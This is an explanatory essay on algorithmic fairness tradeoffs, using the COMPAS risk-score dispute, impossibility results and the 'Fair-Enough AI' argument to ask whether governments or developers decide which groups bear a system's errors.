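# Who decides fairness tradeoffs in AI systems when governments do not

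## What a fairness tradeoff is and where it is settled

Courts, banks, employers and hospitals use statistical models to sort people. A model turns recorded facts about a person into a score, usually an estimated probability, such as the probability that a borrower will stop repaying, a defendant will commit another crime or a patient has a disease. An official or another piece of software then acts on the score. The field of algorithmic fairness studies when such sorting treats people fairly. The debate is older than the field's name, which is recent. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers working on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they cannot all hold at the same time.

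A *fairness tradeoff* is a choice in which improving an AI system for one subgroup, or by one measure of fairness, worsens it for another subgroup or by another measure. A subgroup is a set of people who share a trait such as sex, race, age or nationality, or a combination of such traits. People can use statistics to measure what each option would worsen, but not to determine which option to prefer. Someone still makes the choice, if only by leaving a default in place, and when no law specifies who decides, it can be hard to find out who did.

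Most of the vocabulary comes from one simple operation. The system applies a *threshold*, the score above which it flags, selects or refuses a person, and time then shows who really had the predicted outcome. *Fairness metrics* are numerical tests that compare how a system treats different groups, and four quantities do most of the work in them:

- The *base rate* is the share of a group in which the predicted outcome actually occurs.
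- The *false positive rate* is, among people who will not have the outcome, the share the system wrongly flags.
- The *false negative rate* is, among people who will have the outcome, the share the system misses.
- The *predictive value* is, among people flagged, the share who turn out to have the outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the wrong denominator for the false positive rate. It defines the rate as a share of the people flagged, which would make it one minus the positive predictive value. This report follows the definition in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

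### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that Northpointe sold to American courts. It uses a questionnaire and the defendant's record, but not race, to give a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica accused the tool of bias against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to defendants' later criminal records. Judges there used the scores mainly to decide on pretrial release.

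ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any medium or high score as a flag. It reports that COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, a false positive rate of 45%, and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, a rate of 23%. COMPAS made the opposite error more often with white defendants, rating 48% of white reoffenders low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

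Northpointe rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that ProPublica had chosen statistics that didn't account for the two groups' different base rates, and that by the right statistics the tool was equally accurate for both. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. A judge could therefore take "higher risk" to mean about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) agreed with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluding that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

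Part of the dispute was about method. ProPublica also ran a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for prior crimes, age, sex and later reoffending, and Northpointe called its regression models misspecified. Better analysis could in principle settle that point, but not the argument over error rates, because both sides were reading the same table correctly. Northpointe measured how many of the people flagged went on to reoffend, while ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged. In its reply to the company, ProPublica confused the two measures by describing its 45% error rate as a share of "higher risk" defendants. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University whom the reporters consulted, thought such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from a defendant's.

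The principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the disagreement because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it supports both sides. One side can argue that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, and the other that people who behave the same afterwards should have had the same chance of being flagged.

### One example in full

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people. The base rate is 50% in group A, so 500 people will have the outcome, and 20% in group B, so 200 will. A tool applies the same threshold to everyone, and in both groups it has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%. The tool is fair by Northpointe's test, and it also misses the same share of real cases in each group.

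In group A, the tool catches 300 of the 500 real cases. Those 300 must make up 60% of all flags, so there are 500 flags, and 200 of them are false. The false flags fall on the 500 people who will not have the outcome, which gives a false positive rate of 40%. In group B, the tool catches 120 of the 200 real cases, and 80 flags are false. Those 80 fall on the 800 people who will not have the outcome, a false positive rate of 10%. Someone who will not have the outcome is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though nobody has treated the groups differently at any step.

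Now suppose someone objects and raises the threshold for group A alone, until its false positive rate matches group B's.

| | Group A, shared threshold | Group A, raised threshold | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will have the outcome | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| True flags | 300 | 150 | 120 |
| False flags | 200 | 50 | 80 |
| Real cases missed | 200 | 350 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 10% |
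| False negative rate | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 75% | 60% |

Who gains depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If they are jailed until trial, 150 members of group A who would not have reoffended now go home, but so do 150 who will reoffend and harm others. Group B's figures have not changed, but its members now have a grievance, because one whose score falls between the two thresholds stays in jail while a member of group A with the same score is released. If flagged people instead get a place in a treatment programme, the 150 members of group A who will reoffend and no longer get a place lose out, while those spared a false flag gain very little.

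Lowering group B's threshold until 320 of its 800 innocent members are flagged would also make the false positive rates equal, so a rule that requires only equal rates would permit it. But this would jail 240 more innocent people and help no one in group A.

Chouldechova did this exercise with the real Broward data, reinterpreting the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The likelihood that a flag was correct then depended on the defendant's race, as in the table.

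### The general results

One line of algebra lies behind the example. Write p for the base rate, PV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. False flags make up FPR × (1 − p) of a group and true flags make up (1 − FNR) × p. The ratio of false flags to true ones is (1 − PV) / PV. Putting these together gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PV) / PV] × (1 − FNR)

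If predictive value is 60% and the false negative rate is 40%, a base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 40%, and a base rate of 20% gives one of 10%. If two groups have different base rates but equal predictive value, at least one of their error rates has to differ. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so wherever COMPAS achieved equal predictive value, its error rates had to be unequal in some way, and the tool's design determined only the form of that imbalance.

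Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They showed that a score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. The first condition is *calibration within groups*, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the outcome. The other two are balance conditions, which require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who will have the outcome, and also among people who will not.

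The proof starts from calibration, which forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate. Suppose the average score is x among people who will have the outcome and y among the rest, in both groups. Each group's base rate p must then satisfy p = px + (1 − p)y. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this only if x is 1 and y is 0, meaning the score is always certain and always right. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result applies equally to a panel of human judges assigning probabilities. They also prove an approximate version, in which a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions.

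The exceptions are narrower than they sound. Nobody can predict human behaviour perfectly. With equal base rates, the solution that always exists is to give everybody the same score, which is fair but gives a judge no information. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, add that two groups with the same average risk can still have unequal false positive rates under a single threshold, because risk is more spread out in one of them. The textbook chapter *Classification* points to another exception for yes-or-no flags. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a predictive value of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, but a tool that cautious will usually miss many real cases.

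Later work found a wider conflict. Matsui Smola and Smola sort the main criteria into three notions: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same thing in each group. They show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score satisfies any two of them. They also prove that passing a finite checklist of criteria never certifies a system as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, the system fails some further criterion, even if base rates are equal. The theorem counts every statistical difference between groups as a violation, including differences no one would complain about, which makes the result less alarming. But it does mean that whoever draws up the checklist has chosen which differences count.

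Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Their objection seems right about the word "fairness", but it does not help the official who must still set a threshold that keeps some people in jail and releases others.

That official's options lie along what economists call a *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated some points on it from Broward County data on 3,377 defendants, using their own risk model and fixing the share of defendants detained at 30%. A single risk threshold for everyone prevented the most violent crime, but it detained 32% of the Black defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, against 14% of the white ones. Equalising those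 two rates required separate thresholds by race. It raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Equalising overall detention rates instead raised those two figures to 9% and 17%. These are estimates for one county and one model. It is disputed whether better design can move the frontier far enough to remove the choice, but for any given model and population, someone still chooses a point on it.

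### Where the choice enters

The threshold is the obvious place to look for the decision, but by the time anyone sets it much has already happened.

Someone has to choose what the model predicts. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but nobody observes that directly, so a new arrest is used instead. Following Northpointe's guide for practitioners, ProPublica counted new misdemeanours and felonies within two years, including driving with an expired licence but not traffic tickets or missed court dates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only violent crime. Each definition produces its own base rates, and the gap between base rates causes the conflict. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of that gap comes from policing. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Relative notions of fairness*, makes the more general point that who counts as similar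 to whom depends on the purpose of the decision, which is set by the people running the process.

The next choices are the training data and the features. A model usually makes fewer mistakes about groups it has more examples of, so whoever assembles the training data partly decides which groups bear the errors. Dropping a sensitive trait from the inputs achieves less than people expect because, as *Classification* explains, many weakly related facts can together reveal it. Dropping the trait can also do harm. Women whom COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County reoffended at a rate of 47.5%, compared with 61.2% for men with the same rating. Northpointe had defended COMPAS against charges of racial bias by arguing that the same rating meant similar reoffending rates across racial groups, but this did not hold between women and men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county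 was not using it.

In standard practice, according to Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a practitioner selects a fairness metric, computes it on test data and compares the result with a fixed cutoff. Selecting no metric is also a choice that affects the outcome. According to *Classification*, ordinary training with no fairness constraint tends to produce scores that mean about the same thing in every group, provided the model can detect group membership from its inputs. A developer who doesn't consider fairness will therefore tend to end up close to Northpointe's position, with unequal error rates as a by-product.

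The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is judged to be. If a missed case is k times as bad as a false flag, flagging anyone whose risk exceeds 1 / (1 + k) minimises total harm. Chouldechova cites estimates for criminal justice that put k anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15. At the low end, a court would flag anyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending, and at the high end, anyone with more than a 6% chance. Data about defendants cannot determine the right k. Critics of ProPublica said it should have counted only high scores as flags. But under that stricter definition, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, so the choice of threshold changed the size of the disparity without removing it.

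An organisation that buys a model can also take this step. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested software that sets separate thresholds for each group on a finished model, without retraining it or having access to its internals. Across eight evaluations, in fields from lending to education, the adjustment narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been large, and widened it in 3 of 4 where it had been small. The results are mixed, and the five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla measured the gaps differently.

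Finally, how the score is used can turn a burden into a benefit. Federal courts in the United States have their own risk tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which is meant to direct help and supervision to the people most likely to reoffend. Someone it wrongly flags as high risk may get a service he did not need, while someone wrongly flagged in Broward County may be held in jail until trial.

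### Who might make it

Several bodies could make these decisions, and most of them were involved in the case of COMPAS. A legislature can write the rule itself or only permit the tool. Chouldechova notes that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia allow risk scores in sentencing as long as the sentence stays within accepted guidelines. A regulator can issue a numerical test. Under the four-fifths rule, used by the US agency that polices job discrimination, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact, though what such numbers mean in court is a separate question. Courts rule on the disputes that reach them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, and Stanford researchers wrote in the Washington Post (2016) that its decision cited the controversy. A standards body, which writes technical specifications for an industry,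 can set out how firms must test for bias, and may or may not state which result is acceptable.

That leaves the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, and the *developer*, the people or firm that design and build it. Northpointe wrote the questionnaire, set the cutoffs between low, medium and high scores, and by its own account devised the algorithm to be equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Broward County chose to use the scores for pretrial release and not to use the women's test. After the investigation and the papers that followed, county officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores, so the balance of errors that resulted from Northpointe's design remained the same.

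## The argument that governments stay silent and developers decide

Broward County may have changed nothing out of simple inertia. A more general explanation is that officeholders everywhere have reasons to avoid such choices, and that when they do, the choice passes to the people who build or configure the software. The argument has six steps:

1. Some conflicts between subgroups remain even after good design.
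2. To settle one openly, an official has to say which subgroup will bear more errors.
3. Officeholders lose more by saying so than by saying nothing.
4. They therefore write laws that require several kinds of fairness and don't rank them.
5. Software cannot run on an unranked list. Someone has to set an objective and a threshold, and leaving a default in place is also a choice.
6. So whoever builds or configures the system decides.

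The result is a *delegated value judgement*, a choice between values that someone makes because the responsible authority has left it to them, either by telling them to make it or by saying nothing.

The technical steps are fairly secure, although researchers disagree about how often a better model would remove the conflict. The claims about what officeholders gain and lose are more open to doubt. The conclusion also does not strictly follow, because a regulator, a judge or a purchasing agency may still decide when the legislature is silent. It also narrows the argument from whoever "builds or configures" the system, which includes Broward County as well as Northpointe, to "developers", which includes only the company.

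### Fair-Enough AI

Two law professors, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), make the argument most fully in *Fair-Enough AI*. They imagine a state court system that wants software to score defendants before trial and has narrowed its choices to three products.

| | Accuracy | Errors by group | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Fairly high | Overstates risk more often for Black and male defendants | Less |
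| Option B | Slightly lower | Even across race and sex | Less |
| Option C | As high as A | As even as B | More, and more sensitive |

Option B has a slightly higher error rate for every demographic category, so, read literally, even Black defendants would face more mistakes under B than under A. A court would then prefer A if it cares how often the tool is wrong about Black defendants, and B if it cares how they fare compared with white defendants. Option C avoids this dilemma but reduces everyone's privacy. Bambauer and Zarsky also ask whether the answer changes if judges working without any score would be less accurate and more biased than all three products.

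Governments in Europe and the United States have published long documents on AI and fairness, but Bambauer and Zarsky found none that would settle which AI system a court should buy. The European Union's 144-page AI Act requires accuracy, consistency, comprehensibility, privacy and protection against bias. By their account, it does not set a minimum for each or rank them. In its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), the White House told developers to test their systems for disparities, but did not specify which disparities should worry them or when a disparity is justified. Bambauer and Zarsky call this *abdication*, meaning that lawmakers demand several kinds of fairness without ranking them. The one prominent exception they name is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which acknowledges in its guidance on AI risk that tradeoffs are usual. But the institute lists seven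 characteristics of a trustworthy system and says their importance varies with the situation, so it also leaves the ranking to others.

Bambauer and Zarsky pair abdication with what they call *ad hoc criticism*, in which officials who won't say which kind of unfairness they would accept still condemn particular systems as too biased or too opaque. A critic can always find some measure by which a system does badly. Doctors do this too. A review in the New England Journal of Medicine faulted one set of cardiac risk scores for steering Black patients towards lower-risk treatment and, in the next paragraph, faulted another set for steering them towards higher-risk treatment. Bambauer and Zarsky grant that each complaint is reasonable on its own, since a higher score can lead to treatment a patient needs or treatment he doesn't.

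Their main example comes from the Blueprint, in which the White House cited a lender whose model was much more likely to charge graduates of a historically Black college extra for refinancing a student loan, even after controlling for other credit-related factors. The study behind this claim tested the lender with just three fictional borrowers, who differed only in whether they had attended Howard University, New Mexico State or New York University. Howard is historically Black, but it also differs from New York University in other ways. A student at New York University's 25th percentile on the SAT, an admissions test, scores about 200 points higher than one at Howard's 75th.

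Bambauer and Zarsky then ask the Blueprint's reader several questions. Would the charge of racial bias still hold if the lender gave Howard graduates the same rate as graduates of the University of Idaho, a mostly white school whose students arrive with similar credentials? Does bias mean that Black borrowers default less often than white borrowers on the same terms, or is a gap in prices enough? Should the lender ignore which college an applicant attended even if it helps predict repayment, and if so, how much extra interest should all borrowers pay for the lost accuracy? The Idaho question is partly empirical, because a fourth fictional borrower would show whether the lender was penalising historically Black colleges or less selective ones. More data would not settle the other questions, but a lender that wants to follow the Blueprint still has to answer them.

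Some of the Blueprint's other examples are easier to resolve. In one, a health care algorithm used past spending to measure medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had cost less to treat than equally sick white patients. Correcting this error probably sacrifices no other kind of fairness, and Bambauer and Zarsky accept the criticism of the algorithm.

Governments that are silent about priorities still take action against companies. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025) recounts that the US Attorney in Manhattan sued Meta in June 2022, alleging intentional racial discrimination. Meta's algorithms had disproportionately shown Black Facebook users housing advertisements for majority-Black areas, and white users housing advertisements for majority-white areas. The government sued under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination but sets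 no numerical standard for how evenly an algorithm must distribute advertisements.

Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that companies should make their tradeoffs deliberately and record the reasons. They ask regulators to accept "almost any conscientious and well-considered decision" about priorities as fair enough when no statute, regulation or precedent determines how to resolve a conflict.

### How silent, and for how long

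Much of their evidence for abdication consists of frameworks and guidance, and the Blueprint was not binding. Officials may be vague in a policy paper but much more exact in a rule that courts will enforce. A 2022 article on algorithmic fairness in the Florida State University Law Review argues that existing discrimination law already answers most of the fairness claims people are likely to make against automated decision-makers. If so, American law does more to rank fairness goals than the frameworks suggest, although judges have built that ranking case by case and no legislator has had to announce it.

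Bambauer and Zarsky expect vagueness and abdication "for the foreseeable future", but they don't claim that no government will ever openly endorse a choice that favours one subgroup at another's expense. Their article fits badly with that stronger claim. Their "fair enough" standard gives way wherever the law has ranked the values, and they hope that courts and agencies will use their guide when setting priorities. They also describe a law that made a comparable choice. The Affordable Care Act forbade American health insurers to take existing illnesses into account, which forces people at low risk to subsidise people at high risk. Their prediction, unlike the stronger claim, allows for a few such laws.

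They also assert that the public is not ready to hear a company admit in advance that its algorithm will be wrong more often about one group than another. They cite no survey for this and rely instead on the psychology of tradeoffs, where the evidence is less clear than they suggest.

### Why officeholders might prefer silence

Bambauer and Zarsky blame a human and political instinct to keep hard tradeoffs out of sight, rather than any intent by regulators to deceive. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose chapter *Coping With Trade-Offs* (2000) treats acknowledging tradeoffs openly as a political liability, with qualifications. Tetlock begins the abstract by saying that a reader of the research might get the impression that tradeoffs are too complex, stressful and socially awkward for people to handle well.

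*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports the experiments. It distinguishes a *taboo tradeoff*, which sets a sacred value such as a life against a secular one such as money, from a *tragic tradeoff*, which sets two sacred values against each other. In one experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In the taboo version, Robert could instead spend the $1 million the transplant would cost on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he could instead save another child. Some participants read that Robert had decided quickly and others that he had agonised. They all rated his decision on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined these ratings into a measure of outrage.

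Outrage averaged 1.51 when Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money, 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought, and 5.71 when he chose the money after long thought. Hesitation had the opposite effect in the tragic version, where outrage averaged 4.37 if he chose between the children quickly and 3.18 if he took his time.

Bambauer and Zarsky predict that nearly all compromises in AI design will be taboo tradeoffs in Tetlock's sense. That seems right for a lender that accepts a racial disparity to earn more, but wrong for a court that weighs the liberty of defendants who would not have reoffended against the safety of other defendants' victims. Both sides of the court's choice are sacred in the experimenters' sense, and their results suggest that the public would respect an official who visibly struggled with it. So the taboo explains silence about credit better than silence about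 pretrial release, where the fairness debate began.

Race complicates this, as another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues showed. They asked 330 people to play an insurance agent pricing fire cover for a house in a risky part of a city. To make a fair profit, the company needed about $100 per policy in the safest neighbourhoods and $1,000 in the riskiest, or $430 per policy if it charged everyone the same. Some participants then learned that 70% of residents in the riskiest zone were Black, compared with 10% in the safest, and could change their price. Those with liberal views on race cut it by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. Over half of the liberals lowered their price, while only 2 of the 48 conservatives did.

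An official who had to set this rule in public would anger somebody either way. Charging by risk puts the highest premiums on mostly Black neighbourhoods, and charging everyone $430 makes a household in the safest area pay more than four times its share of the cost. The experiment also shows that participants' responses depended heavily on whether they knew the racial pattern, which an official can avoid mentioning. The results may not carry over to politics, since participants were pricing an invented policy, not voting officials out of office.

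Tetlock's later work suggests that such silence need not be permanent. Tetlock (2003) writes in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that most of the research involved low stakes, and that deference to sacred values must decline as stakes rise because nobody can fund every cause without limit. The paper predicts that governments will then put hidden prices on sacred things, which creates the conditions for fights over blame.

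*Tragic Choices* (Calabresi and Bobbitt, 1978) describes how societies cope with decisions they regard as tragic, such as who gets a scarce lifesaving treatment. One method it discusses is the jury, which can decide such a case without giving reasons, so no official has to state a principle that values one life above another. Calabresi and Bobbitt also thought that societies move from one method to the next as the faults of each become obvious. On that view, official silence is temporary but may return. A risk score could replace a jury as a way to hide the choice, but it would hide it less well, because anyone with the records can work out the principle the score follows.

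Governments may also stay silent to avoid blame, even when no sacred value is at stake. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Suppose a new threshold spares 100 members of one subgroup a false flag but causes 100 false flags in another. If voters weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (a ratio chosen only for illustration), the official who announces the change would need 200 beneficiaries to offset the 100 people harmed.

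According to Weaver, politicians instead keep the issue off the agenda, pass the buck, find a scapegoat, and sometimes give up discretion that could have earned them credit. An unranked list of fairness goals keeps the conflict between those goals off the agenda, and officials can conveniently pass the buck to a vendor's product. Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), describes how officials also protect themselves by handing responsibility to other bodies and by adopting fixed procedures under which no individual seems to have decided anything. Officials can do both by buying an algorithm.

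This account is less charitable to officials than Bambauer and Zarsky's, since it makes ad hoc criticism of developers look like scapegoating. It also implies a different remedy. Better explanations might help if officials avoid tradeoffs by instinct, but officials who are protecting their careers will stay quiet until silence threatens those careers more than speaking does.

Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that executives facing a crisis do better by accepting responsibility than by deflecting blame, because the public then thinks more highly of their leadership. Their finding concerns harm that has already happened, whereas a fairness rule determines in advance who will lose. Still, it suggests that an official who kept quiet when buying a tool could regret it once a newspaper publishes its error rates.

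### What algorithms make visible

Judges, loan officers and admissions tutors made the same tradeoffs before they had software, and few people demanded that a legislature rank the values involved. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains why algorithms change this. It starts from the difficulty of proving human discrimination. A manager who hires on a general impression may lie about his reasons, or may not know them. With an algorithm, an expert can change one fact about an applicant, run the program again and see whether the result changes.

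They give the example of a property firm accused of favouring men. Its hiring algorithm predicts how much an applicant would sell in their first year, and this objective disadvantages women. The plaintiff's experts retrain the algorithm to predict sales over two years, a test they could not run on a manager's intuition. The disadvantage disappears and the firm's total sales barely change, so the firm would have trouble defending its original objective.

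When the goals do conflict, the same methods measure the tradeoff. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine an elite college where admitting more minority students would lower average first-year grades because those students' schools had fewer resources. An algorithm lets the college calculate how much grades would fall, and the researchers write that "we must now articulate a choice."

It matters who "we" are. Their article assumes a legal system that requires firms to store their training data and objectives and hand them over for examination, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. They call the people who build algorithms, and the choices those people make, the Achilles' heel of the approach. Under the abdication argument, the developer is the first to see what each option sacrifices, and may be the only one.

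Bambauer and Zarsky observe that disagreements about fairness had sat in a "polite, dusty stalemate" while nobody could measure them. Now a minister who once left release decisions to judges' discretion can be asked to approve a table of who will be wrongly jailed. That gives the minister more reason to avoid the decision, but the table also makes avoidance easier to expose, as ProPublica showed with Broward County's records. Measurement can also show that there is less to disagree about. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite research on pretrial release in New York estimating that, by detaining only the riskiest defendants, the city could in principle jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would benefit most.

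### From "developers do decide" to "developers may decide"

Bambauer and Zarsky describe an apparently good use of private discretion by the property website Zillow. Research found that Zillow could predict sale prices more accurately if it took account of a neighbourhood's racial makeup. Zillow leaves this out, presumably on purpose, so it in effect estimates what a house would sell for if buyers didn't care about their neighbours' race. The same research found that actual sale prices then moved towards Zillow's estimates. Many people would welcome this result, but it means a company changed what homeowners in some neighbourhoods could expect for their houses. People can approve of that change without thinking Zillow was entitled to make it.

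The six-step argument shows at most that developers do decide. To show that they are entitled to, it needs a further premise, and Bambauer and Zarsky suggest several. One is fair notice, the principle that regulators should not punish a company for breaking a priority rule that nobody had written. That is a good reason for leniency, but it doesn't give developers the authority to decide. A nurse who has to choose between two patients because the doctor left no instructions may deserve no blame, but the hospital may still not want to leave that choice to her next time.

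Critics who get an algorithm withdrawn usually send the decision back to people, which may be worse. Bambauer and Zarsky cite evidence that algorithms in practice have tended to reduce disparities. That evidence bears on whether an agency should use the software at all, but it is much less relevant to who should set the threshold once the agency has bought it.

Their third reason is that lawmakers and the public can learn the downsides of each option from experiments, if companies measure their systems and publish why they chose one design over another. They want governments to protect companies from legal risk in exchange for radical transparency, and point to a "learning lab" in Utah as something close to it. This third reason is the most persuasive because it treats the developer's choice as provisional. But it depends on disclosure, because others can't learn from even a careful choice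 if the developer keeps it private.

Opponents argue that lawmakers should decide when governments have been silent. *Against AI Half Measures* calls AI ethics a poor substitute for law and says that "lawmakers must make the hard calls", including whether some systems should exist at all. Some philosophers go further and hold that only public institutions have the authority to make such choices. Bambauer and Zarsky partly agree, since they begin their guide by asking whether an organisation should be sorting people at all, when a lottery or a queue might do. But developers still need a threshold to use until legislation is passed.

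In the argument's own example, a court system makes the final choice, not the developers. It picks from three vendors, each of which has already settled on a balance of accuracy, equality and privacy. The vendors have real power because they set the options, but a public body that chooses one option over another has made a fairness tradeoff, whether or not it admits it.

"Fair enough" covers almost any considered decision, but Bambauer and Zarsky set a limit by requiring that a system not be *needlessly deficient*. A fault is needless if the developer knows about it or could reasonably discover it, and could correct it without making another kind of fairness significantly worse. In terms of the Pareto frontier, a developer may choose any point on the frontier but has no excuse for stopping short of it.

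How much this limit rules out depends on how many things count as fairness. If only accuracy and equal errors mattered, option A would be needlessly deficient, because option C is just as accurate and treats the groups evenly. If privacy also counts, A becomes defensible. Except in exact ties, each added dimension makes it harder to show that one design is better than another on all of them. Bambauer and Zarsky add several, including resistance to gaming, openness to explanation, and avoiding large differences in treatment between people who differ only slightly. A developer who wants to keep a racial disparity can therefore appeal to many other virtues. The word "significantly" helps to restrain this, since a trivial loss of privacy would not excuse a large disparity. But someone has to decide what is trivial, which is the kind of value judgement the limit was supposed to restrict.

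The limit's reach also depends on how hard the developer has to look for alternatives. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, points out that real models are far from maximally accurate. Developers stop when a model is accurate enough for their purposes, and they could have trained many others. If a reasonable search includes looking through those alternatives, the limit would apply to many systems now in use.

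Developers also have limited control over how people use a model's scores. ProPublica's count of false positives treated every COMPAS score from 5 to 10 alike. In a New York study of the tool, between 28% and 64% of people in that range were rearrested within two years, depending on their score. Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that a judge could release people scoring up to 4, set bail for a 5 or 6, order electronic monitoring for a 7 or 8, and detain only those with a 9 or 10. Most of the false positives ProPublica counted would then no longer lead to jail. Black defendants might still be overrepresented among those wrongly detained, but far fewer people of any race would be wrongly detained. Northpointe could not have made this change, however conscientious it was, because courts decide how to use the scores.

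The "fair enough" standard does not determine who should bear the errors among the designs that pass it. Bambauer and Zarsky themselves point out that the COMPAS figures look different from the position of possible victims. Most violent crime is between people of the same race, so a tool that more often underrated white reoffenders arguably gave Black people more protection against wrongful releases. One vendor could adopt that view and another could put defendants first, each justifying its choice in a careful memorandum. A person arrested in one county could then go home on facts that would have kept him in jail in the next, even though both vendors met the standard.

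## How experts should make value judgements for others

A vendor that weighs defendants' liberty against the safety of possible victims is making a moral judgement as part of its technical work. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid such judgements. If they can't, the next question is whose values they should use.

Many scientists and philosophers used to defend a *value-free ideal*. They held that values may guide which topics scientists study and how society uses the results, but that only evidence and "epistemic" virtues such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity may guide the conclusions. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces the ideal to philosophers who wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s.

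*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues against the ideal of value-free science. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

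The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this risk of acting on a wrong conclusion *inductive risk*. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies the argument to machine learning. For software that recognises human shapes, 70% accuracy is good enough if it switches on the lights in an office, but not if it stops a car from hitting pedestrians. Choosing k in the threshold formula 1 / (1 + k) is a judgement of this kind.

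Johnson also reads the COMPAS dispute as one about inductive risk. People who want equal false positive rates are in effect arguing that wrongly flagging a Black defendant does enough harm that the court should demand more confidence before flagging one. The tool's defenders also argue from risk, because they expect judges to be more biased without it.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses, but should report how probable they are and let others decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to inject a child, and a vet wants to know whether to inject a pet monkey. A scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail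 one of them.

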